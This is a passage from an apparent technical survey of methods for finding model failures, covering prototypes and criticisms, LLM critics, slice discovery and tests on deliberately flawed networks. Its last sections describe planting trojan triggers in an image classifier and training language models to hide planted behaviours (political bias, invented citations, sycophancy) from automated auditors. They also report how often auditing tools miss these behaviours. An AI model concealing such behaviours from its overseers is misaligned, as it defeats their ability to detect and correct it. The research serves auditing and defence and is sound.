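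The same procedure works for a classifier, which outputs label probabilities. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 70% on each of 100 similar photographs. Labels simulated from those probabilities would include about 70 cats, with a standard deviation of 4.6. If only 50 of the photographs show cats, the network is far too confident about this kind of picture. However, the check only tests whether the probabilities match how often the labels occur, and a network can pass it and still make many errors.

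### Prototypes and criticisms

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) compares a dataset with a few of its own points instead of with samples from a model. Its method, MMD-critic, selects prototypes that together resemble the data, and then selects criticisms, which are points that the prototypes represent badly.

A set S of m prototypes gets the score

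$$J(S) = \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in S} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} k(x_i, x_j)$$

The first term rewards prototypes that are close to many data points, and the second penalises prototypes that are close to each other. A higher score means a lower MMD between the prototypes and the data. Trying every possible set would take too long, so the program adds one prototype at a time, each time choosing the one that gives the highest score.

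In a small example, four data points lie at 0, four at 5 and one at 10, and the kernel is so narrow that two points have a similarity of 1 if they coincide and 0 otherwise. As the first prototype, a point at 0 or 5 scores −0.11 and the point at 10 scores −0.78. If the program picks a point at 0, adding a point at 5 raises the score to 0.39, while adding the point at 10 gives 0.06 and adding another at 0 gives −0.11, so the second prototype is at 5. Each prototype's location holds 4/9 of the data but half of the prototypes, so the witness function there is 4/9 − 1/2, or about −0.06. At 10 it is 1/9 − 0, or about +0.11. This is the largest absolute value, so the point at 10 becomes the first criticism.

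The answer depends on the prototypes and on the kernel, as the same nine points show:

| Kernel | Prototypes | Witness at 0 | Witness at 5 | Witness at 10 | First criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 and 5 | −0.06 | −0.06 | +0.11 | The point at 10 |
| Narrow | 0 and 10 | −0.06 | +0.44 | −0.39 | A point at 5 |
| Wide (γ = 0.01) | 0 and 5 | −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.05 | A point at 0 |

With prototypes at 0 and 10, the criticism comes from a large cluster that has no prototype, so a criticism doesn't have to be an outlier. With the wide kernel, the criticism is an ordinary point at 0, where the prototypes are slightly too dense. Because the method takes the absolute value, a user who sees only the selected images can't tell whether the prototypes over-represent or under-represent them. Showing the sign with each image would help.

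To stop the criticisms from being near copies of each other, Kim and colleagues add a term for diversity. A set C of criticisms gets the score

$$\sum_{l \in C} |f(x_l)| + \log\det K_C$$

where K_C is the table of similarities between its members. For two criticisms with similarity k, the second term is log(1 − k²). That is −3.9 if k is 0.99 and −0.29 if k is 0.5. Even the milder penalty is more than twice the witness value of the lone point at 10, so the diversity term can easily outweigh the witness function. Jitkrittum (2017), in a journal-club talk with the same title as the paper, asked what would happen without it.

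Kim and colleagues prove that choosing prototypes one at a time reaches at least 63% of the best possible score under certain conditions. One condition, as Jitkrittum sets it out, is very strict. For nine points, the similarity between any two can be at most 1/870 of a point's similarity to itself, and this limit falls roughly as the inverse cube of the number of points. With a kernel that narrow, all the data points count as unrelated, so the kernel is useless for finding typical examples. In practice, the search is a reasonable heuristic without a guarantee.

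### Testing the prototypes and the criticisms

Kim and colleagues tested the prototypes on USPS, a collection of handwritten digits whose standard split has 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images. They gave each test digit the label of its most similar prototype, without using the criticisms. MMD-critic's error was comparable to or lower than that of two earlier methods for choosing prototypes, and its advantage was clearest with few prototypes.

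For those, they ran a pilot study with photographs of animals. Each question showed six groups, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new photograph that belonged to one of them. The participant had to say which. Four men answered 21 questions each, of which the first three were practice. Jitkrittum's slides reproduce the results:

| What participants saw for each group | Correct | Minutes per question |
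|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| The same number of random images | 55% | 1.31 |
| All 100 images | 56% | 1.86 |

Prototypes seem to help, but the evidence that criticisms add anything is weak. The standard deviations were 20 points with criticisms and 41 without. If these describe differences between the four participants, the standard error of the 12.5-point gap between the two conditions is about 23 points. Participants also took 20 seconds longer per question when they saw criticisms. The number of participants is itself uncertain, since the slides by Kim and colleagues list three rather than four.

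NIPS accepted the paper and published its reviews, two of which identify missing comparisons. One reviewer thought the criticisms looked like the output of an outlier detector and pointed out that the paper did not compare them with any detector's output. Another suggested that participants might have done equally well with prototypes and randomly chosen criticisms. Kim and colleagues' slides list experiments comparing their method with outlier methods as future work.

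Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2017), in *MARGIN*, chose prototypes and criticisms in a different way. They connect each point to its nearest neighbours in a graph. For each point, they remove it and its neighbours from the dataset and measure how much the MMD changes when they put the point back alone. They then compare this value with the values at neighbouring points:

$$I(i) = \Bigl(f(i) - \sum_j A_{ij} f(j)\Bigr)^2$$

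Here f(i) is the value at point i (no longer the witness function), and the weights A_{ij} define an average over its neighbours. A point that differs sharply from its neighbours gets a high score and becomes a criticism. Points with low scores are candidate prototypes.

On the same split of USPS, MARGIN's prototypes did about as well as MMD-critic's when both methods could use the labels, and better when neither could. Anirudh and colleagues also trained a classifier on each method's criticisms alone. MARGIN's led to a significantly higher test error than MMD-critic's, which Anirudh and colleagues count as a success because criticisms should be the least helpful examples to learn from. This test is doubtful because a method could do well on it by choosing scribbles or twenty copies of one unusual digit, neither of which would help anyone understand the dataset.

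### Odd data and network errors

MMD-critic's main limitation for finding a network's failures is that it uses only the data and a kernel, not the network. In the nine-point example, it selects the lone point at 10 as the criticism whether a classifier gets that point right or wrong.

Kim and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing photographs using embeddings from an image classifier instead of pixels, so two photographs are similar if the network represents them similarly. For two breeds of dog, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. The classifier could plausibly make errors on pictures like these, but the method doesn't check whether it did.

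In their slides, they propose going further with the Fisher kernel, which compares the gradients that two inputs produce in a model's parameters. Under this kernel, two inputs are similar if training on either would change the model in much the same way, even if the inputs look nothing alike.

*SAMOSA*, by Kim, Khanna and Agiollo (2025), measures how unusual an input is by how much two networks disagree about it. (Khanna also worked on MMD-critic, but this is a different Kim.) One network gets ordinary training. The other uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters where the loss stays low even if they change slightly. The score is the total difference between their output probabilities:

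$$S(x) = \sum_{c} \bigl|p_c^{\text{sharp}}(x) - p_c^{\text{ordinary}}(x)\bigr|$$

If one network gives a photograph a 90% chance of being a ship and a 10% chance of being a plane, and the other gives 40% and 60%, the score is 1.0. The theoretical argument, which covers a simplified setting, is that the two kinds of training do equally well on typical inputs but differ on atypical ones.

SAMOSA uses the score to choose which unlabelled images to pay people to label when some of the images belong to irrelevant categories. Many methods pick the images a network is least certain about, so they miss an unusual ship that the network confidently misclassifies. SAMOSA's choices raised accuracy by up to 3% over the best earlier methods. Late in training, however, the highest-scoring images are isolated oddities that do little to improve accuracy on other inputs.

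This seems to contradict MARGIN's assumption that atypical points are poor training data, but Anirudh and colleagues trained on criticisms alone, while SAMOSA adds atypical images to a set that already contains typical ones. Adding a few kayak images can improve a classifier already trained on ferries, whereas a classifier trained only on kayaks would do badly on most ships. So whether to remove an unusual training point, give it extra weight or do neither depends on more than how unusual it is.

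When labels are available, a tester can use the witness function on embeddings to compare the inputs that the network gets wrong with those it gets right. In the earlier test set of 10,000 inputs, a weak group of 100 accounts for 50 of the 100 errors. The group therefore contains 50% of the errors and 0.5% of the correct answers. If its members have nearly the same embedding and the kernel is narrow, the witness function there is 0.50 − 0.005 = 0.495. Comparing the whole dataset with prototypes that miss the group would give only 0.01. Clustering the errors is another way to look for such groups.

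Sometimes a network must handle new data that nobody has labelled. Williamson and Henderson (2020), in *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets*, expect a network to do badly on new inputs that have few close neighbours in its training data. Looking for these inputs by choosing prototypes for each dataset and comparing the two sets can mislead. Williamson and Henderson drew two random samples of 250 portraits from the same collection of school yearbooks, so there was no real difference to find, yet the two sets of prototypes had no photograph in common.

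Their solution uses one set of prototypes for both datasets and gives each prototype a separate weight for each dataset. A prototype with a large weight in the new data and a small one in the training data marks a kind of input that the network has rarely seen. Weights also improve the description of a single dataset. In the nine-point example, adding a third prototype lowers MMD-critic's score to 0.33 because the method counts all prototypes equally. With weights of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, prototypes at 0, 5 and 10 describe the data exactly and the witness function is zero everywhere.

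### Language models as critics

A language model can criticize an output in plain words. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained one to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into the code and described them as a reviewer would. This gave the researchers examples with known faults, and they then used reinforcement learning to train the critic on human ratings of its reviews.

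On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the critic's reviews to human ones in 63% of cases. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated flawless by people, mostly in tasks that did not involve code. But it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

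False objections matter more as real errors become rarer. Suppose a network gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It makes 40 correct objections and 95 false ones, so about 30% are correct. If the network improves until only 10 answers are wrong, the same critic makes 8 correct objections and 99 false ones, so only about 7% are correct. Anyone reviewing the objections will spend most of their time on correct answers.

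*CriticAL* (2024), by Li and colleagues, addresses this by returning to Box's kind of check. A language model reads a description of a dataset and a statistical model and proposes statistics that might reveal a mismatch. A program computes each statistic on the real data and on data simulated from the model, and tests whether the difference is significant. The language model thus takes over the choice of T, and the test filters out criticisms that the data do not support. In tests where Li and colleagues created the mismatches themselves, the method reliably found them without reporting spurious ones.

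The filter needs to adjust for the number of statistics tested. If a language model proposes 20 independent statistics for a correct model and the threshold is 5%, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Dividing the threshold by 20 lowers this chance to about 5%. The method also requires a model that can simulate data, so it can't be used on many of the outputs that McAleese and colleagues' critic can review.

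For code, running the program can replace simulation. Xie and colleagues, in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rewarded a critic for how well a second model corrected its code after reading the criticism. A false objection that leads the second model to break working code therefore lowers the critic's reward. This training needed no human ratings and raised the share of programs that passed their tests.

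*RealCritic* (2025), by Tang and colleagues, likewise evaluates a criticism by the correction it leads to. When models without long chains of reasoning criticised and revised their own answers, some became less accurate. A developer using such a critic should therefore count the right answers it makes wrong as well as the wrong ones it fixes.

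## Groups of errors in held-out data

A developer who reviews errors one at a time may not notice what they have in common. Slice discovery automates the search for these common features. A tester runs the network on labelled held-out data, and a program looks for groups of inputs that share a feature and have a high error rate. The tester or another program then describes each group in words.

If the data include details such as the time of day or the type of camera, a program can compare accuracy across their values. But the feature that matters may not be recorded. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of networks that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and some networks learned to rely on the drain, so they often miss the condition in patients who don't yet have a drain. Comparing accuracy by age or sex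 would not reveal this.

### How Domino finds and names a slice

Domino first turns each held-out image into an embedding with a network such as CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions. CLIP places images and text in the same space, so a photograph of a snowy road lies close to the words "a snowy road".

The program then fits a mixture model, which assumes that each input belongs to one of several slices. Within a slice S_j, the embeddings z follow a normal distribution, and each correct label y and each network prediction ŷ has a fixed probability. Domino chooses the slices that maximise

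$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The number γ sets how much the errors count relative to the content of the picture. Suppose the network labels a photograph of an empty sky "bird", and the photograph's embedding and correct label fit two equally large slices equally well. In one slice the network predicts "bird" 80% of the time, and in the other 10%. If γ is 1, the odds are 8 to 1 that the photograph belongs to the first slice. If γ is 0, the odds are even, because the prediction has no effect. If γ is 10, they are about a billion to 1, and the prediction can outweigh almost anything in the picture. With a low γ, the pictures in a group therefore look alike but may include few errors. Raising γ groups the errors together, even if the pictures look nothing alike.

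To name a slice, Domino averages the slice's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. From thousands of candidate phrases, it then picks the one whose embedding has the largest dot product with the difference. For a slice of photographs showing broccoli on pizza, subtracting the broccoli average leaves something close to the embedding of "pizza".

### A benchmark with known weak slices

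To measure how often such methods work, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases, each consisting of a dataset, a model and at least one slice on which they knew the model did badly. They used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The slices were weak for one of three reasons:

- The slice was rare, making up 1 to 10% of its class.
- The label was correlated with something else, as when most pictures of birds also show sky.
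- Up to 30% of the labels in the slice were wrong.

Some cases used trained networks, which may have other weak slices that nobody knows about. A method that found one of those would get no credit, so for other cases the researchers simulated the predictions and scattered any errors outside the known slice at random. In every case, they fitted the slices on one part of the data and scored them on another. The score, precision-at-10, is the share of a slice's ten most typical members that belong to the known weak slice.

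Domino recovered the known slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its top phrase was the slice's name or a synonym for 35% of rare slices, 41% of correlation slices and 39% of slices with wrong labels. These are good results given that Domino chose among thousands of phrases. But it missed nearly two-thirds of the slices, so a developer can't take an empty result as a sign that the network has no weak groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could create a false sense of security.

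Domino's main novelty is its use of a joint embedding of images and text, which helped less with finding slices than with naming them. When the predictions were simulated, CLIP's joint embeddings scored 9 points higher than embeddings from BiT, a network trained only on images. When the predictions came from trained networks, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both scored nearly 15 points higher than embeddings from the classifier under test.

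On correlation slices, a simple baseline that groups inputs by correct label and predicted label also beat Domino's mixture model. This makes sense because if a network mistakes sky for birds, most of its false alarms will be empty skies, so collecting the false alarms is enough to find the group.

### Errors with the same source in the training data

In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) look for slices of the data in which the errors are "wrong for the same reason". For example, a network trained to detect hip fractures at one hospital and then used at another might fail on some X-rays because they contain a pattern left by the first hospital's scanner, and on others because the first hospital had no similar patients. X-rays from the two groups may look alike.

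InfEmbed groups errors that seem to have the same reason, meaning that the same training points influence them in the same way. A training point's influence on a test input is an estimate of how much the loss on that input would change if the developer removed the point. A vector of every training point's influence would be as long as the training set, so InfEmbed computes a much shorter vector for each input that approximately preserves the similarities between the full vectors. It then groups the short vectors with k-means, a standard clustering method.

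If only the network's last layer counts, two inputs are similar when this product is large:

$$(y - p)^{\top}(y' - p')\; x^{\top}x'$$

Here x is the input's representation in the last layer, y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and p contains the predicted probabilities. If a network that tells cats from dogs gives a cat a 90% chance of being a dog, y − p is (0.9, −0.9). For two such cats, the first factor is 1.62. For one such cat and a dog mistaken for a cat with equal confidence, it is −1.62. For one such cat and a cat classified correctly with 99% confidence, it is 0.018. The formula therefore separates errors by type without needing a setting like γ.

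Wang and colleagues report that InfEmbed outperformed earlier methods on two benchmarks. It needs the network's parameters and training data, whereas Domino needs only the network's predictions. InfEmbed explains a slice with training points rather than a phrase, so a person still has to work out what those points have in common.

### Testing hypotheses written in advance

Clustering finds a group of examples before anyone knows what they have in common. Some newer methods start with a description and then check whether the examples that fit it tend to be errors.

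*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models Along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which safety experts choose the dimensions, usually from a specification of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. A general-purpose image model tags each picture along these dimensions, and a program searches for combinations of tags on which the system has low accuracy. The experts can therefore understand every slice the program reports, but it can't find a weakness along a dimension they left out.

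Tagging errors can hide a weak slice. Suppose 5% of pictures show pedestrians in the dark, and a detector is 50% accurate on them and 95% accurate on the rest. If the tagger mistags 10% of the pictures of each kind, it tags 14% of all pictures as dark, but only about a third of those really are. Measured accuracy on the tagged group is about 80%, which makes the weakness look much milder than it is. A tester who knows how often the tagger errs can correct the measured accuracy. Gannamaneni and colleagues include such a correction in their method.

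In *SliceLens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model generates hypotheses about why a detector might miss a bicycle. It lists possible reasons, such as darkness, and adds others based on captions of the data, such as "bicycle obscured by a person". A second model, which takes both images and text, gives the probability that a description fits each marked region of a picture. The program keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as this probability rises. In the researchers' example, it kept the hypothesis about bicycles behind people and rejected the one about bicycles at night.

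Working with regions matters for detection and segmentation (outlining each object), because the network may miss just one of ten objects in a picture. To test this, Zhang and colleagues collected the errors of several detectors and a segmentation network on about 12,000 images. Experts defined 42 slices, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. On the detection slices, SliceLens had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.31 for the better of two earlier methods.

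That lead fell from 0.42 to 0.10 in a fairer comparison. A revised version, *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), added a newer competitor and gave the competitors a more recent language model, GPT-5.2. The best of them then scored 0.63. Much of the original advantage may have come from the competitors' weaker models and older methods.

In *SEG4SEG*, Weng, Petersen and colleagues (2026) adapted existing slice discovery methods to medical image segmentation, where an error is a badly drawn outline rather than a wrong label. They categorized the possible sources of systematic error and tested the methods on four kinds of failure they had created and two that occurred naturally. The adapted methods could identify systematic errors without anyone annotating the groups.

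### Slices from a network's own concepts

A description from a separate model may be unrelated to how the network reached its answer. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts a person can understand, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predict the label from those concepts alone.

For the inputs that the network got wrong, CB-SLICE changes each predicted concept in turn and measures how much the label probabilities move. It keeps the concepts with the largest effect and clusters the errors by the network's scores for those concepts. To explain a cluster, or slice, it reports the concepts that most determine which inputs belong to it and whether the network predicted those concepts correctly.

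Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known weak groups. One of these, Waterbirds, contains images of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Most water birds appear on water and most land birds on land, so the weak groups are water birds on land and land birds on water. The table gives the share of a slice's ten most typical members that belong to the right group, then the same share for the whole slice.

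| Dataset | Domino, top ten | CB-SLICE, top ten | Domino, whole slice | CB-SLICE, whole slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The columns for the whole slice show that precision-at-10 can overstate how well a method works. On Waterbirds, most of the ten pictures in Domino's slice that a developer would look at first come from the right group, but three-quarters of the whole slice does not. CB-SLICE has an advantage on this measure because it clusters only errors, where the weak groups are already common, while Domino sorts all the inputs.

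Scores from different papers aren't comparable. Domino scored between 0.53 and 0.72 on Waterbirds, depending on the network, in tests by Konforti and colleagues, but a perfect 1.00 in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The two groups used different networks, and Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where birds on the wrong background are rare.

In the digit experiment, the network had to give the sum of two digits, and the concepts help a developer see where it went wrong. In one slice it read a 3 on the right as a 2, so it answered 5 instead of 6. In another it recognised both digits as 1 but still gave the wrong sum, because in training nearly all such pairs had been red and these were not. The fault in this second slice lies in the step from concepts to label, which contradicts the researchers' own claim that systematic errors in these networks must originate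 in the concept predictions.

CB-SLICE works only on concept bottleneck models. A developer with an ordinary network would have to supply the concepts and train a concept bottleneck model, which may not make the same errors as the original network.

### What people conclude from a slice

Finding the right group is only useful if somebody draws the right conclusion from it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people do, using 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. The students saw groups of 20 photographs in which a network had often missed an object, such as a giraffe or a train. For each group, they described the kind of photograph they thought the network did badly on. Some groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method, and some consisted of randomly chosen errors.

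The researchers then looked for photographs that matched each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the object in general. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photographs | Descriptions that were correct | Standard error |
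|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points |

Domino clearly helped, but PlaneSpot's lead over random errors could be due to chance. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the conclusions drawn from its slices were wrong, and a company that acted on those would have spent money collecting the wrong pictures. The true rates of correct conclusions may be lower than measured, because the researchers took the matching photographs from the same collection that the programs had searched, and some of them may have been errors the students had already seen.

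Students also marked how many of the 20 photographs in a slice fitted their description, but this number had almost no correlation (0.06) with whether the description was correct. When at least 15 fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for the two methods overall.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that the programs cause this by favouring errors. Suppose a network finds 70% of giraffes, with or without trees in front of them. In 200 photographs of giraffes behind trees, it misses about 60. A program looking for similar-looking errors can pick 20 of those 60, and anyone who sees them will conclude that trees are the problem. The slice leaves out the roughly 140 photographs in which the network found the giraffe, just as the car detector's error table left out its successes.

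The students also often disagreed with each other. Three students described each slice, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the slices from the two methods and all different for 30%. A team could treat differing descriptions as separate hypotheses and test them all.

### Slices that look weak by chance

Even a random group can have a low score, and a program that examines enough groups will find some that do. Suppose a network is 90% accurate on every kind of input, so it has no weak slices. On 50 inputs it makes 5 errors on average, but the probability of 10 or more is

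$$\sum_{k=10}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\, 0.1^{k}\, 0.9^{50-k} \approx 0.0245$$

If a model is 90% accurate overall and a tester measures it on 1,000 random slices of 50 photographs each, about 25 slices will score 80% or less by chance. Someone who looks through the errors in one of these slices may well find a common feature, because any small set of photographs has something in common.

There can be far more than 1,000 candidates. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, an older method that combines tags produced 38,639 combinations of up to three tags. If each contained 50 inputs and the network had no real weakness, about 950 would score 80% or less by chance. SliceLens proposed only 102 hypotheses for the same data, so far fewer would score that low by chance. A variant of InfEmbed tends to make such false findings more likely, because it keeps splitting groups until it finds one below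 a chosen accuracy or the groups become too small.

A statistical test helps only if it accounts for how many patterns were searched. Zhang and colleagues rightly point out that a high error rate doesn't prove a systematic failure, but chance patterns can also pass the main test in *GH-ESD*. The test fits a line to errors against the probability that a region matches the hypothesis. It does this in many overlapping windows, which may contain as few as five regions, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. If five regions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the network errs only on the last, the slope is 2, ten times the threshold. The benchmark would mostly hide this weakness, because Zhang and colleagues replaced the network's predictions outside the 42 known slices with the correct answers, which removes most of the stray errors. They also describe a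 stricter version of the test that requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation.

The remedy is to test each suspected slice on fresh labelled inputs, ones not used in the search. If the 25 false slices each get 50 fresh inputs, on average only 0.6 of them will score 80% or less again. A real slice with a true accuracy of 70% will do so 96% of the time. Confirming a milder weakness takes more data. With 200 fresh inputs and a cut-off of 85%, a slice with a true accuracy of 80% scores at or below the cut-off about 97% of the time, and a false one does so about 2% of the time.

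A tester without fresh data can instead divide the significance threshold by the number of slices, as with the statistics that a language model proposes. With 1,000 slices and a threshold of 5%, a slice of 50 examples then needs at least 16 errors to be significant. But a slice whose true accuracy is 70% has that many only 43% of the time. Searching on one set of 50 examples and confirming on another finds such a slice 92% of the time, but needs twice as many labels.

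The tester must also decide which fresh inputs belong to the slice without looking at the network's answers. Domino's mixture model includes the predictions, so using the full model to sort fresh inputs could collect the new errors in the same slice and make it look weak again. Choosing inputs by a written description avoids this. If the hypothesis is that the network misses broccoli on pizza, the tester can collect new photographs of broccoli on pizza and count how many the network gets right. Collecting inputs this way also saves labelling when the slice is rare. If the slice makes up 1% of the data, a random sample would need about 5,000 inputs to include 50 from it.

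### Causes, and failures with no examples

A confirmed slice shows that errors go together with a feature, but the feature may not cause them. Konforti and colleagues examined a slice of the Waterbirds data in which their network mistook land birds on water for water birds. The background alone doesn't fully explain these errors, because the network classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In this slice, it had also wrongly predicted that the birds were medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds. The predicted size and the background together seem to have produced the errors. A tester can check such an explanation by changing one feature at a time, for example by pasting the same bird onto a different background.

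The three kinds of slice in Domino's benchmark can all have the same low accuracy, but they need different repairs because their causes differ. A rare slice needs more examples, and a correlation slice needs examples that break the correlation. If the labels are wrong, more data with the same faulty labels won't help. Sometimes it isn't clear what the members of a slice share. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) criticizes slice discovery in medicine for this, because a group may be "clinically opaque" to the doctors who would have to act on it.

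Slice discovery also can't find a failure that has no examples in the held-out data. If one input in 10,000 is of a certain kind, a random test set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. One example isn't enough to form a group, and a tester would need about 500,000 labelled inputs to expect 50 of that kind. Conditions that never occurred where the data was collected, such as a new scanner or a first snowfall, will be missing however large the test set is. To find those failures, a tester has to collect data somewhere else or create the conditions in a simulator.

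## Tests on networks with planted flaws

Researchers train a known flaw into a network and check whether a discovery method, or a person using it, finds the flaw. This helps measure what the method misses, which a list of the failures it found can't show. SoundnessBench did this with counterexamples, and Domino's benchmark with weak slices. The same design can test searches for flaws that never appear in the held-out data.

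Software engineers use a similar idea, called error seeding, to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. Suppose a method finds 7 of 10 planted flaws, along with 14 flaws that nobody planted. If natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, those 14 are about 70% of the natural flaws, so about 20 exist and 6 remain. If natural flaws are only half as easy to find, those 14 are 35% of them, so 40 exist and 26 remain. The estimate depends heavily on how closely the planted flaws resemble natural ones. It is also uncertain because the sample is small, since finding 7 of 10 flaws is compatible with a true detection rate from about 35% to 93%.

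### Trojans in an image classifier

A trojan is a planted link between a trigger, such as a sticker in a photograph, and a wrong output. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier by altering or relabelling a small share of its training images and training it a little further. They used three kinds of trigger:

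- A patch is a small picture pasted into the image. A smiley face made the classifier answer "bullfrog".
- A style changes the texture of the whole image. An elephant-skin texture made the classifier answer "ice cream".
- A natural feature is an object already in the photograph. The researchers relabelled some photographs that contained a fork as "cicada".

Half of the patch and style trojans worked only on images of one class. For example, a green star made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan. To plant this trojan, the researchers also added the star to pictures of other things without changing their labels.

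On new images, the patches produced the planted label 92 to 98% of the time, the styles 82 to 100% and the natural features only 31 to 43%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points, which alone would give a tester no reason to suspect planted flaws.

Casper and colleagues first tried 16 attribution tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer. They gave each tool images that already contained a patch trigger and measured how well the highlighted area matched the patch. Most tools struggled to beat an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines and doesn't use the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. These are poor results for an easy version of the task, since a tester who already had images with the trigger could look at what the network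 got wrong.

The researchers then tested nine methods that build a trigger from scratch. For each trojan, each method generated 100 images intended to produce the wrong label, and the researchers kept the best ten. Participants looked at these ten and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Of the 1,000 participants, 100 saw the output of each method and the other 100 saw the output of all nine.

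No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time. The most helpful were two versions of the feature-level attack described earlier, the automated copy-paste search, and one method that generates an image to activate the output for the chosen label. TABOR, which was designed to recover trojans, was among the worst. People who saw all nine sets of images did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. No method was generally successful with style trojans.

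The multiple-choice format makes even these results look better than they are. If a share k of people recognise the trigger and the rest guess, the share of correct answers is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{8}$$

so 50% correct answers would mean that only 43% of people recognised the trigger. The researchers also told each program which wrong label to aim for. Someone examining an unfamiliar classifier would have 1,000 labels to consider and no list of possible triggers.

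### Automated investigation of language models

A language model accepts any text as input, and some flaws appear only on certain topics or after several exchanges. In an automated investigation, one model (the investigator) tests another (the target). The investigator writes prompts, reads the replies and forms a hypothesis, for example that the target flatters its users. It then writes prompts that should get different replies depending on whether the hypothesis is right, and uses those replies to revise the hypothesis.

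In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models to measure how well this works. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. These include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations when asked for sources on AI safety.

They planted each behaviour either by training the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, or by training it on 40,000 invented documents that described the model as behaving that way. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked. Some models learned only from replies that revealed nothing, while others were also penalised for replies that revealed the behaviour. This gives four versions of each behaviour.

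The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it had to name ten possible behaviours, and a separate program judged whether any of them was correct. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each target with each set of tools. One tool supplied summaries of test conversations from the automated auditor introduced in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025). The table shows how often the investigator succeeded with some of the tools.

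| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Access to the target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Petri summaries | Chat | 30.9% |
| Starting the reply, generating a user's message or continuing plain text, one input at a time | Control of the text format | 34.5–35.0% |
| Starting the reply, in batches | Control of the text format | 51.6% |
| Generating a user's message, in batches | Control of the text format | 53.2% |
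| Continuing plain text, in batches | Control of the text format | 58.0% |
| Adjusting activations towards honesty | Internal activations | 22.3% |

In the batch versions, another model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and the investigator receives all the results. Without this help, the same techniques were no better than chat, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs where it could prompt the target to continue plain text, it never did.

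The 58.0% average combines very different results. With that tool, the investigator succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents. The four groups are the same size, so the investigator must have averaged about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations. Continuing plain text may work so well on the models trained on documents because it resembles how they learned the behaviour. On models trained on conversations and penalised for revealing the behaviour, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

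Access to the target's internal activations helped only with some models. On the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received no penalty, five tools that used the activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the penalty, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Adjusting the activations towards honesty did particularly badly because it often made the target admit to faults it didn't have, which wasted the investigator's time.

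As with image trojans, different methods found different flaws. The investigator identified one planted behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries but in only 17 with chat alone. For a behaviour involving animal welfare, chat did better, with 60 successes compared with 37 using Petri. A tester who used only the tool with the higher average would miss some behaviours that the other tool usually finds.

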